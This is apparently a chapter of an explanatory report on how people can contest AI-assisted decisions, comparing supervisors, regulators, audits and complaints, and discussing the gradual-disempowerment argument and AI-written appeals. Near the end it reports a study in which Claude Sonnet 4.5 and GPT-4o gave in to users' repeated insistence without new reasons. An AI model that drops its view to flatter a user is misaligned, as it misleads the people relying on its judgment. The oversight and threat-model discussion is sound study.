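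Changing a rule means treating people differently depending on whether their cases are decided before or after the change. An applicant with a score of 0.8 might be refused on 30 June and approved on 1 July. The bank can defend that difference if it announced the date in advance and had a reason for the change, but less easily if managers can move the date to suit their lending targets. It can reduce the unfairness by reconsidering recent refusals under the new threshold without waiting for people to apply again.

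## Comparing many challengers with a central overseer

After the bank lowers its threshold to 0.75, someone has to check that it follows the new rule and that the rule works as its supporters expected. Refused applicants and charities can do part of this work by complaining. Central oversight gives the work to one authority, which can start checking without a complaint. How the two compare depends largely on how well official overseers detect problems and how many wronged people complain, both of which researchers have measured.

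### Supervisors, boards and regulators

The overseer closest to a decision is an assigned supervisor, such as the loan officer who signs off on refusals. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), supervisors are usually people who know the field or are trained to detect AI failures. A supervisor who handles every case sees one applicant's file at a time and can change that applicant's decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) calls this keeping a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in only when necessary, so she might pause all refusals after a sudden rise but would not read Ana's file.

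An internal board, such as a bank's risk committee, reviews totals rather than individual files. It can see that the bank refuses more people in one district than another, and it can change the threshold or have developers retrain the model. But it depends on the bank's managers for information, and its members often depend on them for their jobs. A regulator can demand records from many banks and compare them. It can also impose fines or order changes, but only where the law gives it that power, and it may not look closely at a particular bank for years.

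In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) arrange such roles in layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. A developer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and retrains the model if needed. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. People in one layer pass on risks they cannot deal with themselves. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers shared responsibility so loosely that each might leave the checking to the other.

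Research on these roles mostly concerns the professional who uses the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that it matters just as much whether the person subject to a decision can question and reshape it.

### The case for a central overseer

Central oversight is most valuable to people who do not know that anyone has wronged them. In the loan tests on writing style, a language model favoured flawless English but almost never mentioned it, so a refused applicant would have had no reason to suspect it. A regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in their English and compare the answers. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) likens this kind of audit, for one well-defined fault, to a police officer checking a district for illegally parked cars. Other audits resemble a detective's work, because the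 auditor starts with only a loose idea of the problem and has to piece it together from examples. An applicant with only one refusal letter could not carry out either kind of audit.

An authority with legal powers can also obtain confidential records. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists legal disputes over policing and security technology and notes how much access the challengers had to the system. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had full access in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and secured a five-year ban on the company's use of facial recognition. The plaintiff in a 2020 case against the department store Macy's had no access and got no remedy. Access may not explain the whole difference, since a strong case can make access easier to win. Private challengers sometimes get access too, as the plaintiff did in *Williams v. Detroit*, a 2024 facial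 recognition case that changed police policies.

A regulator can employ statisticians that most charities cannot afford, and it can apply the same test to every bank. If three charities each define a wrongful refusal differently, a bank may choose the definition that suits it. A regulator with the power to suspend a system can also act before harm spreads. The Dutch families wrongly ordered to repay childcare benefits waited about eight years for the tax authority to abandon its algorithm.

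Central oversight can also be slow. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, acknowledge that human review can delay urgent decisions, such as in a medical emergency. They recommend active human involvement for medium and high risks and lighter monitoring for low ones. Under this approach, a bank might have officers read mortgage refusals but monitor only the overall pattern of decisions on small overdrafts.

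### How well supervisors catch mistakes

Many laws assume that a human supervisor will notice when a system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found little evidence for this assumption. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others leave the final decision to human discretion, or require oversight to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

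Supervisors often defer to a system even when they have contrary evidence. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. People who overrule an algorithm may also make things worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

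A system can also change what its supervisor cares about. Green reports that in simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. People tend not to notice this shift. A loan officer who sees a repayment score on every file might give less thought to how badly an applicant needs the loan, even though nobody at the bank has decided that need should matter less.

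The largest recent experiment tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to lend to or to hire. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for money or decided how much of a small loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some participants had no AI, while others received advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

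The warning did not change how often people took the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed it in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so these professionals were not simply obeying it. But they were no more sceptical of the discriminatory model than of the fair one, so their independence did not protect applicants. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overruled it to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

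A hiring experiment at the University of Washington found a similar pattern. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices reflected the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations. People may follow an AI's bias even if they say they distrust AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI.

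Supervision sometimes works. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overruled many of the tool's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that people have taken control of self-driving cars in time to avoid danger. But it describes an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

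The conditions that Gaube and colleagues set out help explain these results. A supervisor needs information that reveals the fault, and must notice and interpret it correctly. She also needs the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a practical way to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training supervisors on cases with known mistakes and ensuring that overruling the system does not harm their careers. A loan officer who sees only a score, and whose bonus depends on how many files he closes, has neither the information nor the incentive to intervene.

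Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human monitors only where evidence shows they prevent harm in that setting. A bank could test its officers by planting 40 known errors among their files. If they caught only 10, the bank could no longer tell a regulator that human review makes its system safe.

Green wants to go further and make institutional oversight, rather than human oversight, the main safeguard. A government agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any human supervisors could do their job. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Some uses would be banned. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable, the decision could rely mainly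 on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people would decide unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them.

The proposal shifts responsibility from front-line staff to the leaders who chose the system. It also considers values, because even a perfect supervisor cannot correct a system with the wrong aim. Green worries that good supervision would make such a system harder to oppose. But the proposal has not been tested in the way it would require agencies to test their supervisors. An agency could write a persuasive report, and public reviewers could miss the same faults as its staff. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which discusses the experiment with banking and hiring professionals, also concludes that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends keeping supervisors but giving them data on their own possible biases,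 and having organisations monitor outcomes continuously.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they studied how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that critics who thought Congress neglected this duty were looking for only one of two kinds of supervision. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups report problems, and it responds when they do. Congress then spends little time on work that nobody objects to, and the people who raise the alarm do much of the work of finding problems. According to the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*, legal and political scholars have largely adopted the distinction.

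Fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to report problems, carries over to AI-assisted decisions only in part. It depends on people noticing the problem, but a refused applicant may have no sign that a model misread her file. Congress can also choose which complaints to answer, and it has a reason to favour groups whose votes or money it wants. A bank has a similar reason to favour complaints from its most profitable customers.

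The fire alarm analogy is more useful for disputes about values, because it shows that a challenge to a value works only if it reaches someone with power over the rule. A group that complains to Congress about an agency applying a bad law reaches the body that can change the law, whereas Beth's complaint about the threshold goes to the bank's customer service department, which can only apply it.

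American police forces came to rely less on patrols and more on calls from the public. *How the Public Became the Caller* describes how new communications technology gradually let private individuals decide which problems deserved police attention. Their calls went to centralised call centres whose staff lacked the authority and local knowledge to manage the demand, and elected officials lost much of their control over police strategy. A financial regulator that only answered complaints could lose control of its agenda in the same way, and would spend its time on the concerns of the people who complained most.

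### Who complains and who stays silent

It is hard to tell from complaints alone who stays silent. If one town files fewer complaints than another, its people may be more reluctant to complain or may have less to complain about. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an economist at the FTC, separated these explanations using nine cases against companies for alleged fraud and similar practices. The companies' records identified their victims, so Raval could compare where victims lived with where complaints came from.

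Most victims did not complain. The lowest rate was 0.35 complaints for every 1,000 victims, in a case where people typically lost between $40 and $90. The highest was about 144 per 1,000, in a case involving a bogus business opportunity that cost people about $2,800 on average.

Complaint rates also differed between areas. After adjusting for factors such as income and education, Raval estimated that complaints per victim fell by 61 percent as the Black share of an area's population rose from zero to 100 percent, and by 43 percent for the same rise in the Hispanic share. The pattern appeared for both large and small losses, so Raval doubts that the reason was people not knowing they had lost money or where to complain. Lower social trust seems a likelier explanation. The data describe areas, not individuals, so they do not show which residents failed to complain.

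Earlier research seemed to point the other way. *Unhappy customers* (2010) reports on a study of more than 24,000 US complaints, in which people with low incomes and people in rural areas complained less but minority status had little effect. Raval notes that this study did not account for how many people in each group had been harmed. If a group suffers twice as much fraud and its victims complain half as often, it will file as many complaints per head as anyone else. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2020) found that heavily Black areas filed more complaints per head than others, which fits the earlier results if their residents are victims much more often.

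People who do complain also get different results. *Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (2021) found that poorer and richer areas filed equal shares of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But complaints from areas with the lowest incomes and largest African American populations were about 30 percent less likely to bring financial compensation than those from high-income areas with few African American residents. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), which analysed nearly two million complaints to the same agency, suggests one reason. People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and companies responded to these differences. A form that asked everyone what remedy they wanted and which documents they had might narrow the gap.

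The organisation that receives complaints also affects how many it gets. The Legal Services Board (2022), which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, reviewed research on "silent sufferers" and found that people weigh the time and effort of complaining against the likely benefit. They also consider whether the provider seems responsive. A bank that ignores complaints may therefore receive fewer of them and report the fall as an improvement.

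None of these studies is about automated decisions. Complaint rates for those could be even lower, because a fraud victim can see that money is missing, while a rejected applicant may never learn that the bank made a mistake.

### An invented example

This example uses invented figures to compare an audit with complaints. A bank has made decisions about 500 people and wrongly refused 200 of them. An auditor who examines a random 1 percent of the decisions, or 5 files, can expect 2 wrongful refusals among them. If 5 percent of the wronged people complain, the bank receives 10 complaints from them, but if only 0.5 percent complain, it receives 1.

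| Method | Wrongful refusals expected to come to light | Chance that none comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of 1 percent of decisions | 2 | 8 percent |
| Complaints from 5 percent of those wronged | 10 | Almost zero |
| Complaints from 0.5 percent of those wronged | 1 | 37 percent |

The audit should reach 1 percent of the 200 wronged people, so complaints reveal more cases whenever more than 1 percent of those people complain. This threshold is the same however many people the bank has wronged. The complaint rate was below 1 percent in five of Raval's nine cases and above it in the other four. Neither method is better in general, and a regulator cannot tell which is better for a particular system without some idea of what share of wronged people complain.

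Unlike complaints, a random sample can also show how common a problem is. Ten complaints might mean that 20 people were wronged, or 200. But five files are too few for a good estimate, since finding 2 errors among them is compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. With 400 files chosen at random from a large system, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, even if the system had judged 12 million people. A reliable audit therefore needs to check a much smaller share of the decisions in a large system than in a small one.

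When some victims are less likely to complain than others, a regulator can also misjudge where the harm is. Suppose that 150 of the 200 wronged people live in a city, where 6 percent complain, and 50 live in the countryside, where 2 percent complain. On average, the bank would receive 9 complaints from the city and 1 from the countryside. A regulator would conclude that 90 percent of the harm was in the city, when the true figure is 75 percent. Raval proposes giving more weight to complaints from places where victims are less likely to complain. In this example, counting each rural complaint three times as much as an urban one would correct the proportions. For real complaints, Raval estimated that those from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. But weighting can't help if nobody in the countryside complains, which has a 36 percent chance of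 happening in this example.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees which refusals were wrongful. An auditor who used the bank's old threshold of 0.9 as the standard would have found no errors in the 340 refusals of people who would have repaid, even after reviewing all of them. An applicant can complain that the standard itself is wrong, but an auditor will examine it only if they are told to or decide to.

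### Cost, capture and shared blind spots

Complaints cost the authority little mainly because applicants have to gather documents, write a letter and wait, usually without pay. Green objects to the right to human review partly because it places this burden on people whom a decision has already harmed. The bank or the taxpayer pays for an audit, which seems fairer when the bank profits from the system.

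Experience is also a kind of expertise. A regulator's statisticians will be better than most charities at estimating default rates, but a charity that works with carers will know sooner that a loan form doesn't account for them. The difference in speed is also smaller than it looks. A supervisor can stop a refusal before it reaches the applicant, but a regulator may take years to finish an investigation, as the Dutch authority did with Uber.

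A bank can weaken oversight more easily if there is only one overseer. It can offer the regulator's staff better-paid jobs, lobby to cut its budget, or supply records in a form that nobody can use. Winning over applicants, charities, journalists and unions all at once would be harder, which is one advantage of separating powers. But many challengers may still depend on one complaints office, which the bank can then focus on influencing. Wealthy groups can also dominate an open process. A lenders' association can answer every consultation, while a debt charity may have time for one a year.

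Many challengers, as a group, are less likely than one overseer to miss a problem, but only if they are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator has a 70 percent chance of noticing that a loan form disadvantages carers, while each of ten charities has only a 20 percent chance. If the charities' chances are independent, the probability that all ten miss the problem is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, compared with 30 percent for the regulator.

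Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the bank hides the relevant records so well that no charity could notice the problem. The charities' combined chance of missing it rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11, or about 33 percent, and adding more charities could never bring it below 25 percent. The regulator, which can demand the records, now does slightly better. But a regulator's blind spots do more damage in another respect because they affect every bank it supervises.

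Central overseers may have more power to change a value but less reason to question it. The bank's risk committee could lower the threshold, but its members may never have met anyone the bank refused. A regulator may think the threshold is too high but have no legal power to intervene. Individual complaints have a different weakness. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that laws built around individual rights leave people little room to contest how AI systems concentrate power or reshape public life. It calls for checks and balances with several centres of authority. A group that can challenge a rule on behalf of everyone the rule affects fills part of this gap.

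Other writers also prefer to spread oversight widely. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for many legitimate centres of oversight so that no single institution imposes its moral view. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that nobody can supervise every algorithmic decision, so societies should teach people in all kinds of roles to recognise when a system needs scrutiny. Both papers argue that such arrangements are desirable, but neither tests whether they catch more problems. Education would also do little for an applicant who recognises a problem if nobody is obliged to answer her.

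### When control is fragmented

Dividing control of an AI system among many organisations does not by itself protect people from abuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems used in policing, welfare, transport and war, and found that both centralised and fragmented systems can serve authoritarian ends.

Centralised systems can escape oversight because the authorities that run them also control the checks or exempt themselves from them. By 2022, Sfera, a facial recognition system that passengers use to pay on the Moscow metro, had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. Russia exempts law enforcement from its restrictions on biometric data. Israel's military used a system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza, and said that analysts checked whether each target met legal criteria. Sania and colleagues cite investigative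 reports that analysts spent only 20 seconds verifying that a target was male, which would mean that human review provided almost no oversight.

The fragmented system in the study is a network of cameras that read licence plates in more than 6,000 US cities. A private company, Flock Safety, supplies the cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations, and these customers own the data they collect. Police have to record why they search the data, but they often enter reasons too vague to audit. Informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state restrictions. A driver who objects may find that the company, the police and the neighbourhood association each say another is responsible, and none of them can shut down the whole network.

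The study cannot show which arrangement is more dangerous, because it has only one clearly fragmented case and because Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them for later work. One of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, does show what central responsibility can achieve. Amsterdam's government developed it to detect welfare fraud, and tests found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others. The city ended the project after a series of bias audits, and SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled.

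Flock's network has many operators, but that doesn't mean it has many effective challengers. A driver's complaint would be stronger if one body had to answer for the whole network, as Amsterdam's government could for SlimmeCheck. Contestation probably works best when many people can challenge a system and one clearly identified body has to respond.

### Combining inspections with complaints

The simplest combination uses complaints to trigger audits. In the invented example with 500 people, the 1 percent audit had an 8 percent chance of finding nothing, and the lower complaint rate left a 37 percent chance that nobody complained. If these chances are independent, both methods fail only about 3 percent of the time. A single well-founded complaint, or one error found in the audit, could require the auditor to examine 50 more random files. She would expect to find 20 wrongful refusals, enough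 to show that the problem was widespread.

A trigger based only on complaints would still neglect quiet areas. The regulator should also send auditors to places where people file fewer complaints than expected from the number of refusals. The random part of the audit should not depend on complaints, since the bank could otherwise avoid inspection by discouraging them. Each audit would also improve the regulator's estimate of how many wronged people stay silent, which it needs to weight future complaints.

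Complaints can guide overseers inside an organisation too. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained in response to patients' reports. This gives patients some influence over the system, although the officer still decides which reports matter. A fixed trigger for review, like the one suggested for appeals, would limit that discretion.

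Another combination is a regulator with a duty to answer groups. The EU's AI Act does not require authorities to rule on complaints, but a stronger law might entitle recognised groups to a reasoned public reply within a fixed time. If a charity argued that a threshold of 0.9 was too high, the regulator would have to obtain the bank's figures, which the charity cannot get, publish the number of defaults and wrongful refusals at several thresholds, and explain whether it would act. Answering complaints would take staff away from other work, so the law would need criteria for rejecting repetitive or frivolous ones, and someone outside the regulator to hear disputes about those criteria.

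The right balance depends on what people can see, how much they stand to lose, and whether they dispute the standard itself.

| Decision | Most suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A language model may penalise imperfect English | Paired tests by a regulator | Applicants cannot see why the model refused them |
| A bank overcharges many customers by a few dollars | Random audits | Few people will complain about a small loss |
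| An agency cuts a disabled person's care | Individual appeals with free help, backed by audits | The person knows about the harm, but may struggle to document a case |
| A model reads an urgent brain scan | A supervisor who has passed tests on known errors | A complaint would come too late to prevent harm |
| A bank sets its lending threshold | Challenges by groups, with a regulator obliged to provide figures and answer | Experts can predict the results but cannot settle which result is better |
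| Police search a surveillance database | An independent inspector with full access, whom outside groups can call in | The public cannot see the searches, and the police should not judge their own |

An organisation that uses both methods can also learn from cases where their results conflict. If audits find many errors but nobody complains, the bank should find out whether its refusal letters hide the grounds for a complaint or its complaints process discourages people. If complaints keep arriving even though audits show that the bank applied its rule correctly, the complainants may be objecting to the rule itself, so more audits of the same kind are unlikely to help.

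## Keeping human influence as AI takes over more of the process

Complaints and audits change a decision system only if the organisation running it has a reason to act on them. A bank may respond because a court can fine it, because customers might leave, or because its own loan officers refuse to apply a rule they consider unfair. AI could weaken some of these reasons. It is also changing how people write challenges and how organisations read them.

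### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control to AI slowly, even if each AI system does what its operator asks. Other accounts of how humanity might lose control usually describe a sudden takeover.

They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but only because people put pressure on them. Some of this pressure is explicit, as when people vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Some is implicit, because institutions cannot function without people's work, taxes and cooperation. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to fund schools and extend political rights, even if nobody campaigns for them.

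AI then takes over more of the work and more of the decisions. Organisations that keep people closely involved fall behind rivals that are faster and cheaper, so even reluctant managers automate. As institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike does little harm to a company that can run without its staff, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies loses less by neglecting its citizens. If an institution already profits from something that harms people, AI will also help it do so more effectively.

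These losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that grow rich from automation can lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually and permanently lose the ability to influence outcomes, or even to secure what they need to live.

Some of the historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens they do not need to tax. The comparison suggests that states relying on AI instead of human labour would also face pressure to become less responsive, but it does not show how strong that pressure would be. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built beforehand can survive such a change. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* makes the stronger claim that human usefulness is most of the reason why civilisation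 serves human interests. That share is hard to measure. If law, habit and conscience are also a large part of the reason, people could lose their economic value and still keep more influence than the argument predicts.

### Which challenges depend on leverage

The argument threatens some forms of contestation much more than others.

| Challenge | Why the institution responds | What AI could change |
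|---|---|---|
| Employees strike or sign a petition | It needs their work | AI can do the work |
| Officials or loan officers refuse to apply a rule | It needs them to carry out decisions | Software carries out the decisions |
| Customers leave | It needs their money | Households may account for less of the spending |
| People protest in the streets | The government fears unrest or lost votes | AI can help police predict and prevent protests |
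| People appeal or sue | The law requires an answer | Little, while courts are independent and officials obey them |
| People vote for new rules | Elections decide who governs | Elected politicians may rely on AI to draft and interpret laws |

The Google employees who petitioned against Project Maven had leverage because the company needed their work. The adults with disabilities who sued Idaho over their care budgets had little economic power over the state, yet they won in court. Their win is evidence that legal rights can work without leverage, which is important because many people who contest welfare decisions also have little economic power.

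Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the law also depends on people. Judges interpret it, officials apply it, and police officers can refuse an order. Legislators can repeal a right to appeal, and they may find this easier if the people who rely on it come to matter less to the state. Legal rights are therefore probably the safest basis for contestation in the near term, but whether those rights last depends more on people's leverage. If so, it makes sense to try to secure strong rights while institutions still need people.

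Rights may lose their effect even when they formally remain in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how institutions might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a good reason, until people still have formal authority but no longer have effective influence. For example, a bank might keep its appeals office open after everyone who understood the lending model has left.

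### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that some versions of the argument may be plausible but calls the economic part "unconvincing as stated". People who lose their wages could, for instance, live on shares in AI companies or on payments funded by taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens receiving such payments would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. On shares, they cite Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power when an economy grows quickly. The English landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats remained rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners would lose relative power than that they would become destitute.

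*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection applies to the prediction that AI will replace people in nearly every role, but the threat to contestation requires much less progress, because existing models can already score applicants, write complaints and summarise appeals. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact.

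Another fair objection is that ordinary people never had much control. Even a large majority of citizens cannot simply make a company switch off a system they dislike. It is therefore more useful to compare the influence people keep as AI takes over with the influence they have today, which few organisations measure.

### AI-written challenges

AI makes challenges easier to write, which could help people who now stay silent. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells public agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words and make it clearer. *Generative complaints* mentions signs from the United States that AI is particularly useful to people who are less proficient in English. An assistant could also remind people to ask for a refund and attach documents, both of which better-educated complainants already do more often.

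Several complaints bodies have reported sharp increases in complaints. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 percent from 2,264 in 2024. The office believes this is partly because AI tools recommend it to people who ask for help. Its inquiries rose only 19 percent, from 415 to 492. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than a year earlier. The authority says people are using AI more often to complain, and that their complaints can include irrelevant information or legal arguments that do not apply in Australia.

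These figures do not show how much of the growth AI caused. *Ombudsman receives highest number of public service complaints in over 30 years* (2026), from Ireland's Ombudsman, reports 5,297 complaints in 2025, up 11 percent, and describes this as part of a continuing rise. Some of the growth elsewhere may also reflect longer-term trends.

The evidence that some AI-written complaints are poor is largely anecdotal but comes from several countries. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes letters to English hospitals that run to dozens of pages and contain invented information. Park's *AI-generated complaints create new headaches for insurers* (2026) describes a complaint to a large Korean life insurer that relied on a nonexistent law. Such letters waste the reviewer's time and can bury a good point. *Generative complaints* notes that counts of complaints don't show whether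 AI makes them more or less likely to succeed.

Public consultations struggled with the volume of comments before AI. Caputo describes an American air-quality rule that took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 comments. Most comments on major rules are copies of form letters, so the total is weak evidence about AI. Caputo also writes that AI-generated comments are already flooding consultations, but cites only a commentary from January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Whatever the volume is now, a campaign can use AI to reword one comment thousands of times, which makes copies harder to detect.

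### When AI reads the challenges

Suppose four reviewers at a bank each decide 20 appeals a week, and the number of appeals rises from 80 to 240 a week. The bank can hire eight more reviewers, spend a third as long on each appeal, or have a model read the letters first. The model will probably be the cheapest option. It is still mostly a prediction that organisations will automate their reviews because of AI-written complaints. The European Ombudsman, for instance, says only that the office has had to adapt its working methods.

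If a model reads the letters first, the outcome may depend on its summary. Beth, the applicant who thinks the bank's threshold is too high, might use an assistant to write two pages about it. The bank's model might reduce them to "disputes decision, no new evidence". Although this would save both sides time, the officer would then confirm the refusal without seeing Beth's argument, so she would have no influence on the decision.

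Caputo proposes a better use of AI for public comments, which would also suit appeals. Software would group comments by the issue they raise, and the agency would publish an answer to each group. The agency would count copies as a sign of how many people care about an issue, but not as independent evidence. A bank could use this method to recognise that 20 differently worded objections are about the same threshold. The software could put an unusual objection into a familiar group, so staff should read every letter that fits no group well, along with a random sample of the others.

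Automation can also make a successful challenge more powerful. If one loan officer among hundreds is biased, reversing one of his decisions may change little else. Caputo points out that a court-ordered correction to a shared algorithm reaches every case the system handles.

Someone still has to be able to tell when the system is wrong, and people can lose that skill. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reviews studies of how decision support affects its users. In one study, auditors who had mostly worked with support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another, students wrote more specific feedback with an AI tool, but their feedback became shorter and more generic when researchers took the tool away. That study did not test long-term effects. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that designers warn users when a system may be unreliable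 and that organisations train people in ways that protect their skills. A bank could have its officers decide some appeals before they see the model's output.

Other papers make broader predictions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls it "capability debt" when an organisation keeps up its visible output while losing the skills and review capacity behind it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions treat human deliberation as a cost, delegate more to AI, lose the ability to judge it, and finally make contestation impossible. The studies of auditors and students support the link between delegation and lost skill, but the rest of the chain is conjecture.

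### Many challengers, few models

Challengers may become less independent of one another if most of them consult the same few models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines AI delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By this definition, an applicant delegates if she lets a model choose her grounds of appeal and sends the appeal without considering others, but not if she only asks the model about a deadline.

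Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that nobody yet knows how common delegation is, because most studies measure what people intend to do or say they do. There is better evidence, from controlled experiments, that generative AI makes different people's writing and ideas more alike even as it improves individual pieces. Whether it also makes complaints more alike is an open question.

In the earlier example, ten charities each had a 20 percent chance of noticing that a loan form disadvantages carers. Now suppose the charities rely entirely on AI models to look for problems, and that a model gives all its users the same answer.

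| Who looks for the problem | Chance that each notices it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent charities | 20 percent | 11 percent |
| One model shared by all ten | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Three independent models | 20 percent | 51 percent |
| Three better independent models | 50 percent | 13 percent |

With one shared model, ten charities are no better at finding the problem than one. Three better models would almost make up for the loss, but only if they miss different things. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect the real effect to depend on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how much users vary their questions. Personalised systems, models from different cultures and users who distrust AI could all weaken the effect.

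Models can also pass on their developers' values. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies that found systematic political and cultural leanings in widely used models. If popular assistants treated a threshold of 0.9 as ordinary prudence, many applicants might never think to object to it.

Assistants that agree too readily cause a different problem. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) wrote 198 short conversations in which a user asks for guidance, expresses a contestable view, and then insists on it without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 percent of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4 percent of a subset of 100. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its position, the coders judged that it had a good reason in 18.4 percent of cases and simply gave in to the user in 49.1 percent.

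The study is small, and developers have since released newer versions of both models. The researchers designed the conversations as a stress test and told coders to count ambiguous cases as giving in, which may exaggerate the problem. Still, the results matter for contestation because both models resisted pressure best when facts could settle the question, and worst on personal and professional matters where values were at stake.

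Applying these results to appeals is conjecture, but they suggest what to test. An agreeable assistant would help Beth say what she already thinks, so it might preserve her view better than one that steered her towards a standard complaint. But it might not warn her that defaults can ruin borrowers, a point the bank is sure to raise. A similar model reviewing appeals for the bank might favour applicants who repeat themselves over those who give reasons. Charities can reduce these risks by writing down their own objections before they consult a model, using models from different companies, and asking for the best case against their view.

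### AI that represents people

Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among the possible remedies for disempowerment. These are systems that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea. It proposes that AI systems and institutions work from "thick models of value", which record why people care about something as well as what they choose. For example, a simple ranking might show that a customer prefers a threshold of 0.75 to 0.9. A thick model would add that she worries about refused applicants turning to more expensive lenders. If cheaper loans became available elsewhere, her representative would know that her reason had weakened.

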